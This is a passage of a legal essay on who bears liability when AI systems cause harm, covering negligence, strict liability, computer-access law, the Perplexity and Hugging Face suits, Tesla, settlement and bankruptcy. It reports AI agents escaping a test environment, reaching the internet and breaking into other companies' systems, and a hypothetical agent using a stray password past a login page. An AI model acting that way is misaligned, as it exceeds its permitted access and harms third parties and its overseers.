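The deployer is the warehouse's best target. The developer will argue that the deployer should have restricted the agent, and the deployer will reply that it bought a model that was supposed to respect login pages. Control can be divided even further. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into other companies' systems, and it blamed a "misunderstanding" in which Irregular, a firm it had hired for testing, gave the models internet access.

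The warehouse has one advantage over the victim of a human hacker. When a criminal misuses a product, the manufacturer can argue that the crime caused the harm. An agent is not a person and cannot commit a crime, so neither company can make that argument. The warehouse's main weakness is that many states do not let a business recover in negligence for purely financial harm done by a stranger, and judges disagree about whether a corrupted database counts as damaged property.

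### Strict liability

If both companies were careful, a negligence claim fails and the warehouse bears the loss. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Product liability does not require carelessness, but the warehouse would have to show that the agent was a defective product, and would face the same objection about financial loss.

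Courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the usual test, the activity must be uncommon and must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using an agent to track a shipment meets neither condition. Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with some safeguards switched off is at least uncommon.

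Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He also wants punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because no developer could pay for an actual catastrophe.

The economic case for strict liability rests on Steven Shavell's 1980 argument that negligence law regulates how carefully people do something but not how often they do it. Suppose a test is worth $50,000 to a developer. Even with every reasonable precaution, it has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million in damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $100,000. Under negligence, a developer that took those precautions would owe nothing, so it would run the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $100,000, so it would cancel the test or find a safer one.

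Critics reply that developers do not receive all the benefits of their work, either. If the same test exposed software flaws whose repair saved other companies $80,000, it would be worth $130,000 in total, more than the expected damage, but the developer would still cancel it under strict liability. Ryan Abbott argued in 2018 that strict liability also discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines, and proposed judging computers by the negligence standard instead.

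I find Weil's argument strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, where few people other than the developer can take precautions. It is weaker for ordinary products such as Whitlock's, where strict liability for the developer could give the deployer less reason to restrict the agent.

### Principals and agents

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the logistics company had given Whitlock's request to a human clerk who used the stray password, a jury might well have found that the clerk was doing his job, even if he did it badly. Treating the AI agent like the clerk would make the deployer liable without proof of carelessness.

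No court appears to have applied an employer's automatic liability to software. The obstacle is that an agent, in law, has to be a person. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law many courts follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law hold AI systems to objective standards of behaviour, because they have no intentions to examine, and make the people and companies behind them responsible.

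The agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is a company, so the case isn't an exception. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, let him sue Workday as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants. Federal discrimination statutes explicitly cover an employer's agents, but negligence law has no such clause, so the ruling would do little for the warehouse.

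*Mobley* offers some evidence of how courts respond to political signals. Under President Biden, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law filed a brief supporting Mobley. Lin accepted its argument that Workday could be an agent but rejected its argument that Workday was an employment agency. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact claims, in which a neutral practice hurts one group more than another. Less than a month later, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join his disparate impact claim under the age discrimination statute, which Trump's order had not changed.

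### Contracts

Software that acts on its own poses fewer problems for contract law than for tort law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If Whitlock's agent had ordered 400 chairs instead of 40, she might have had to argue about whether she could cancel an order she never saw.

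The warehouse has no contract with any of the three parties, so their contracts with each other cannot limit its claim. But those contracts may decide who ends up paying. If the developer's contract caps what it owes the deployer at a year's fees, the deployer could pay the warehouse $400,000 and recover very little from the developer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.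 The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also easier than the warehouse's, because answering customers was what Air Canada had set the chatbot up to do.

### Computer-access law

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seems to fit the break-in best. It lets a company sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered for the first time how the Act applies to an AI agent.

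Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity it did not allow this and sued in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the appeals court suspended her order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

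On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions on where to click, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges reasoned that the statute punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that this person was the user because the assistant is a tool and not a person. They rejected Amazon's claim under California's similar statute for the same reason. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

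Under this reasoning, the warehouse might have nobody to sue for unauthorised access. If the agent ran through Whitlock's browser, she accessed the warehouse's system, but did not intend to. If it ran on the deployer's servers and logged in directly, the deployer may have accessed the system, a possibility that Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the ruling leaves open. The warehouse would still have to prove that the deployer intended to do so.

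In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) reports that the judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable in tort. Perplexity's users may also be liable, because Amazon can enforce its terms of service against them.

The ruling contains language the White House would like. The judges wrote that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). They were weighing the public interest, so the remark would matter little in a suit for damages like the warehouse's. A George W. Bush appointee wrote the opinion, two Trump appointees joined him, and Chesney is a Clinton appointee. But Amazon develops AI too, so a judge who wanted to favour the industry would have had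 no clear side to take. The opinion also follows a 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the statute, with a majority that included appointees of presidents from both parties.

### The Hugging Face suits

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so it has no other company to blame. Two suits over the incident are in state court in San Francisco, neither of them filed by Hugging Face.

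Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the earlier lawsuit on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access statute and asks for an injunction rather than money. The suit relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 1, 2026. Under that law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

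Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other parties, and plaintiffs must still prove their case. The computer-access statute requires LASST to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so AB 316 probably does not stop OpenAI from arguing that nobody there knew what the agents were doing. LASST seems to have anticipated this argument, because it alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

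The timeline will therefore matter. In August the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) dated the agents' escape to July 9, two days before they breached Hugging Face's main systems. LASST, drawing on reports that OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR published later that month, alleges that agents had reached the internet by May 26. It says OpenAI took the compromised software offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. It also says about 700 agents took part in the break-in on July 10 and 11. If LASST is right, OpenAI restarted the tests after a serious warning, which would be good evidence of negligence but would not by itself prove that anyone knew about Hugging Face.

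The *Perplexity* ruling may help LASST argue that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. If an agent is only a tool and the person using it is the one who gains access, that person seems to be OpenAI, which ran these agents itself. The San Francisco court, which is applying a California statute, may find the ruling persuasive but isn't bound by it.

LASST also has to show that it suffered its own injury, and it points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

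California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that its practices are a public nuisance and unfair competition. He does not need to prove that he was injured himself. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its risky practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

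A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. California's courts have been fairly receptive to such claims, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld most of a nuisance ruling against makers of lead paint. But Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the doctrine to opioids in 2021. Bonta will have to persuade a judge that the risk of future break-ins already interferes with the public's rights.

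### Tesla and the federal rules for cars

The largest American award so far for harm from an automated system followed a crash in Florida in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

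In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. A human's obvious carelessness does not necessarily protect the developer, because a jury can divide the blame, as it might between the developer and deployer of Whitlock's agent.

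Three Republican attorneys general, from Florida, Alabama and Georgia, have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would lower the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They mainly argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), relaying a report by Electrek. Florida's James Uthmeier, who leads the effort, is also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, so even one politician can send conflicting signals on AI liability.

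Washington could influence car cases more easily than most others because a federal agency already regulates car safety. But no federal standard governs how a system like Autopilot must perform, so Tesla has no rule like the one that protected Honda in *Geier*. In September 2025 the Transportation Department announced plans to adapt its standards on equipment such as gear shifts, wipers and lights for driverless cars. These changes would hardly affect a claim that Autopilot let a driver stop watching the road.

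A 2017 bill that passed the House would have stopped states from regulating the design of automated vehicles while keeping common-law claims, but it died in the Senate. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, brought back a version in early 2026. The larger risk to plaintiffs may come later, if Congress tells the Transportation Department to write performance standards for automated driving. If the department deliberately leaves companies a choice of safety designs, as it did with airbags, a manufacturer could argue, as Honda did, that a state lawsuit over its choice conflicts with federal law.

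### Where precedent is thin

No federal rule does the same for software agents, and the political signals about them conflict. The clearest protection the White House wants for developers covers misuse by third parties, so it does not seem to apply when an agent breaks into a system by itself. Senators from both parties have called for more liability to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

State officials have been at least as active. In August, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa Republican Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in and said it may have violated state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026).

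The judges in *Perplexity* noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Early rulings will probably have unusual influence because other judges will have few alternatives to cite. A government brief could also carry more weight than in an ordinary negligence case, where judges can rely on decades of precedent. News reports on the two San Francisco suits mention no federal filing. If the Justice Department did support OpenAI there, it would have to explain why a company should not be liable for a break-in by its own agents, five months after Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to commit break-ins.

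## How often do these cases reach a judgment?

Most American lawsuits end without a ruling on who was right. In *The Vanishing Trial* (2004), the law professor Marc Galanter found that trials ended 11.5 percent of federal civil cases in 1962 and 1.8 percent in 2002. The share has since dropped below 1 percent. In 2009, after studying two federal districts, Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated that about two-thirds of cases settle, fewer than the 90 percent or more that lawyers often cite. Injury suits settled more often than most. Judges end many of the other cases on motions, and plaintiffs abandon some.

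Copyright suits over AI have multiplied much faster than rulings on them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a website that tracks the suits, counted 46 by the end of June 2025 and 90 by March 10, 2026. Wilf-Townsend cited a count of 105 that May, and Harfield (2026) reported eight more in November. But in July, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, found only three rulings on whether AI training was fair use, all more than a year old.

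Three out of 105 suits is just under 3 percent. That understates what the courts have done, because many of the suits are new and the website counts suits separately even when one judge is handling them together. A single ruling in the OpenAI litigation could answer the question for a dozen suits. But even three out of the 46 suits filed by June 2025 is only about 7 percent.

| Suit | Filed | First win on the merits | Position in early December 2026 |
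|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | May 2020 | February 2025 | Upheld on appeal, September 2026 |
| Autopilot crash suit against Tesla | 2021 | August 2025 | On appeal |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | June 2025 | Other claims unresolved in July 2026 |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | December 2023 | None | Fair use motions pending |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | June 2025 | Settled |
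| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | None | Settled |

*Ross* took more than six years to reach an appeals ruling, even with an early appeal. According to Montgomery-Reeves, the trial judge allowed the early appeal at both sides' request, after ruling on 2,243 headnotes.

### Settling before a precedent

A developer facing many similar suits has a reason to settle some of them that a single plaintiff lacks, because a precedent set in one suit can change what the developer expects to pay in the others. In a hypothetical case, 33 families sue a developer, and each would receive $5 million if it won. The first suit to reach an appeals court will set a precedent that raises or lowers the developer's expected cost in each of the other 32 by $1 million.

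If the first family has a 70 percent chance of winning, the developer expects to pay it $3.5 million. The precedent would also cost the developer $12.8 million on average in the other suits (0.7 × 32 − 0.3 × 32). The developer should therefore be willing to settle for up to $16.3 million, far more than the family could expect to win in court.

If the family has only a 30 percent chance of winning, the developer would rather fight than settle, because the expected award is $1.5 million and the precedent would save it $12.8 million on average. Most of the resulting precedents therefore come from cases the developer expected to win.

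A plaintiff who cares more about the ruling than the money can refuse to settle, but few can afford to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks the copyright suits are probably attempts to gain leverage in settlement talks, with developers buying licences to head off more suits.

### Claims that never reach a judge

Many companies put an arbitration clause in their terms of service. It sends disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decisions create no precedent, and it usually bars users from suing as a group. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court has enforced these clauses even where state law would not. Few people pursue a claim alone. A 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that consumers filed only a few hundred arbitration claims a year over six kinds of financial product, including credit cards.

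In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, citing terms her son accepted at 15 that capped its liability at $100. Courts often let minors cancel contracts, and an arbitration clause generally doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, such as the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had been using ChatGPT. Paul Hadley, the hypothetical kidney patient, is in a weaker position because he probably accepted the pharmacy's terms when he installed its app, and the developer might try to rely on them too.

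Plaintiffs in federal court must also show standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages on that claim, because the bureau had not sent the others' files to any business. Many harms from AI are likewise spread thinly across many people. In November 2024 a federal judge in Manhattan, Colleen McMahon, dismissed a claim that OpenAI had stripped copyright details from news articles used in training, because the publishers had not shown that the removal hurt them. Another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, let The Intercept proceed with a similar claim. State courts can set looser standing rules, which is one reason to sue there.

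A class action could make small claims worth bringing, but a judge must first certify that the members' claims are similar enough to try together. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class of people exposed to asbestos because their exposure, illnesses and medical histories differed too much. Patients who got bad advice from Hadley's chatbot would have the same problem. Copyright owners are easier to group. *Bartz* was the first AI copyright case in which a judge certified a class, and Anthropic agreed to settle about six weeks later.

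### Cost and secrecy

*America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues against governing AI through lawsuits. It says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system go to lawyers and overhead. That looks too high. A 2022 study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also wants fewer lawsuits, found that injured people received 53 cents of each dollar. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2005 that claimants had kept about 42 cents in asbestos litigation, one of R Street's cautionary examples. Even on these figures, the system is an expensive way to compensate injured people.

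R Street also complains that standing rules, arbitration and class certification keep many injured people out of court, and that lawsuits will drive small developers out of business. These complaints seem to conflict but could both be true. People with small losses may get nothing, while a start-up may settle a weak suit because defending it would cost more.

Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew, but the public often does not see it. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of federal suits over defective products and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of them. In the chatbot cases, Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had not disclosed the terms of their settlements and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Judges can refuse to allow secrecy, as Judge Vince Chhabria did in *Kadrey* when he rejected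 Meta's request to hide parts of filings about its use of pirated books. He concluded that Meta mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity.

### What bankruptcy does to an injury claim

Even if a plaintiff wins, the developer may be unable to pay. The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

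Computing costs probably contributed much more to Character.AI's bankruptcy than the lawsuits did. Bot Mutiny cites 404 Media figures showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would have lost money even if nobody had sued. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits will destroy the AI industry.

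A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most suits against the company. Injured people must instead claim a share of the assets that remain after lenders with collateral and the professionals who run the bankruptcy are paid. If the company disputes an injury claim, a federal trial court decides it. State governments can usually continue suits that enforce their consumer laws, as Kentucky might against Character.AI, but they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy.

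Character.ai announced on December 2 that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain company claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part of the winning bid as $24.7 million, so the two sales would bring in about $45 million. The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Unless it has substantial other assets or insurance, people with unsettled injury claims are unlikely to receive all they are owed.

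They also could not easily pursue the new owner. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). An earlier contract with Smirks and Pangs, for a $10 million opening bid, required the court to find that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). If the final order includes that term, someone harmed by chats in November 2026 could claim only against what remains of the old company, even though the new owner would still be running the same chatbot in January. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

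Injured people can still sue other companies that share the blame. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), a case about the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot wipe out claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. This makes Judge Anne Conway's decision to keep Google in the *Garcia* suit more important, because Google can pay a large judgment that Character.AI evidently cannot.

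On November 20, a coalition of state attorneys general asked Shannon to exclude sensitive user data, and the models trained on it, from the sale, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). The coalition cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models. In 2022, for example, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete any algorithms it had built on data that a dieting app for children had improperly collected.

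### The hollow hope and its critics

*The Hollow Hope* (1991), by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, makes the classic argument that courts can seldom produce major social reform by themselves, because they depend on other branches for support and cannot carry out their own rulings. His main example is school segregation. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), only about 1 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The figure reached 91 percent by 1972, after Congress had tied federal money to desegregation.

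Rosenberg's argument applies less well to damages, which courts can collect without help from other officials. He also accepted that courts are more effective when someone can penalize those who resist or when a ruling can take effect through a market.

Wilf-Townsend argues that delay favours developers because the industry grows so fast while the suits drag on. As the *New York Times* suit moved from docket entry 1,082 to entry 1,266 in early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion. The Third Circuit ruled against the AI company Ross in September, but Ross had closed years earlier, so the ruling put no thriving business at risk. Judge Sidney Stein's ruling on OpenAI will be a much better test of the argument.

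Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that delay does not always favour developers. A hospital that cannot tell whether it would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use one. He suggests safe harbours, agency rules, outside auditors and faster court procedures. R Street prefers industry standards and supervised trials of new products, with courts enforcing existing laws.

MacKenzie, the retired judge, and other defenders of litigation reply that the threat of suits can be enough to change how companies behave. The best evidence comes from tobacco suits. Smokers began suing in 1954 and collected almost nothing for four decades. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In Minnesota's suit, discovery produced roughly 35 million pages of documents, many of them showing what the companies had known about addiction. In 1998,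 after Congress failed to pass a tobacco bill earlier that year, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, stopped advertising on billboards, and raised prices by 45 cents a pack.

This is strong evidence that the threat of verdicts can change an industry even when Congress does not act. It also supports the sceptics, because the change came 44 years after the first suit and no individual smoker received the states' money.

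The opioid lawsuits are weaker evidence. Thousands of local governments sued drug makers, distributors and pharmacies, mostly after 2016, and the settlements exceed $50 billion. But opioid prescriptions had been falling since 2012, so the suits cannot explain most of the decline. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and a judge approved its final plan only in November 2025. The plan involved roughly $7.4 billion, of which well under $1 billion was due to individual victims.

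### Changes to chatbots and insurance

Two chatbot companies changed their products soon after families sued. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on September 2, 2025, a week after the parents of Adam Raine filed their complaint. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s and added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

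Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Character.AI's restriction on minors followed a judgment. Given the timing, the suit likely prompted OpenAI's announcement. Character.AI's restriction is harder to attribute to lawsuits because it came a year after Megan Garcia sued and one day after Josh Hawley and other senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children.

In theory, insurance spreads this pressure, because an insurer that expects large claims can charge careless companies more. So far, insurers seem more eager to avoid AI risks than to set a price for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

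Very few AI cases had reached a verdict by then, so insurers were probably reacting to uncertainty more than to losses. An exclusion might make a company more careful, since the company would have to pay for its own mistakes, but it could also leave less money for victims. If Hadley's pharmacy were a small independent shop with a policy containing this exclusion, he might win his case and collect very little.

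### What delay does for Congress

Congress can change the law that applies to a lawsuit for as long as the case is pending, even on appeal. When it gave the gun industry immunity, it ended suits that cities had filed years earlier. But Congress cannot order federal courts to reopen a final judgment, as the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995). Almost none of the large suits against AI developers has reached a final judgment, so a statute passed in 2027 could still end claims filed in 2023.

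The White House has asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts. When the courts take this long, that also favours developers, because they keep training models in the meantime. Settlements prolong the wait. *Bartz* settled without an appeal, so the western states still have no binding ruling on AI training for Congress to override.

State attorneys general avoid several obstacles that stop private plaintiffs. A user's agreement to arbitrate doesn't bind the state, and an attorney general can seek penalties for thousands of violations without certifying a class. If private claims continue to settle or stall, more rulings on AI liability may come from suits like those nine states have brought against OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. That would give politics another way to influence AI litigation, because voters in 43 states elect their attorney general.
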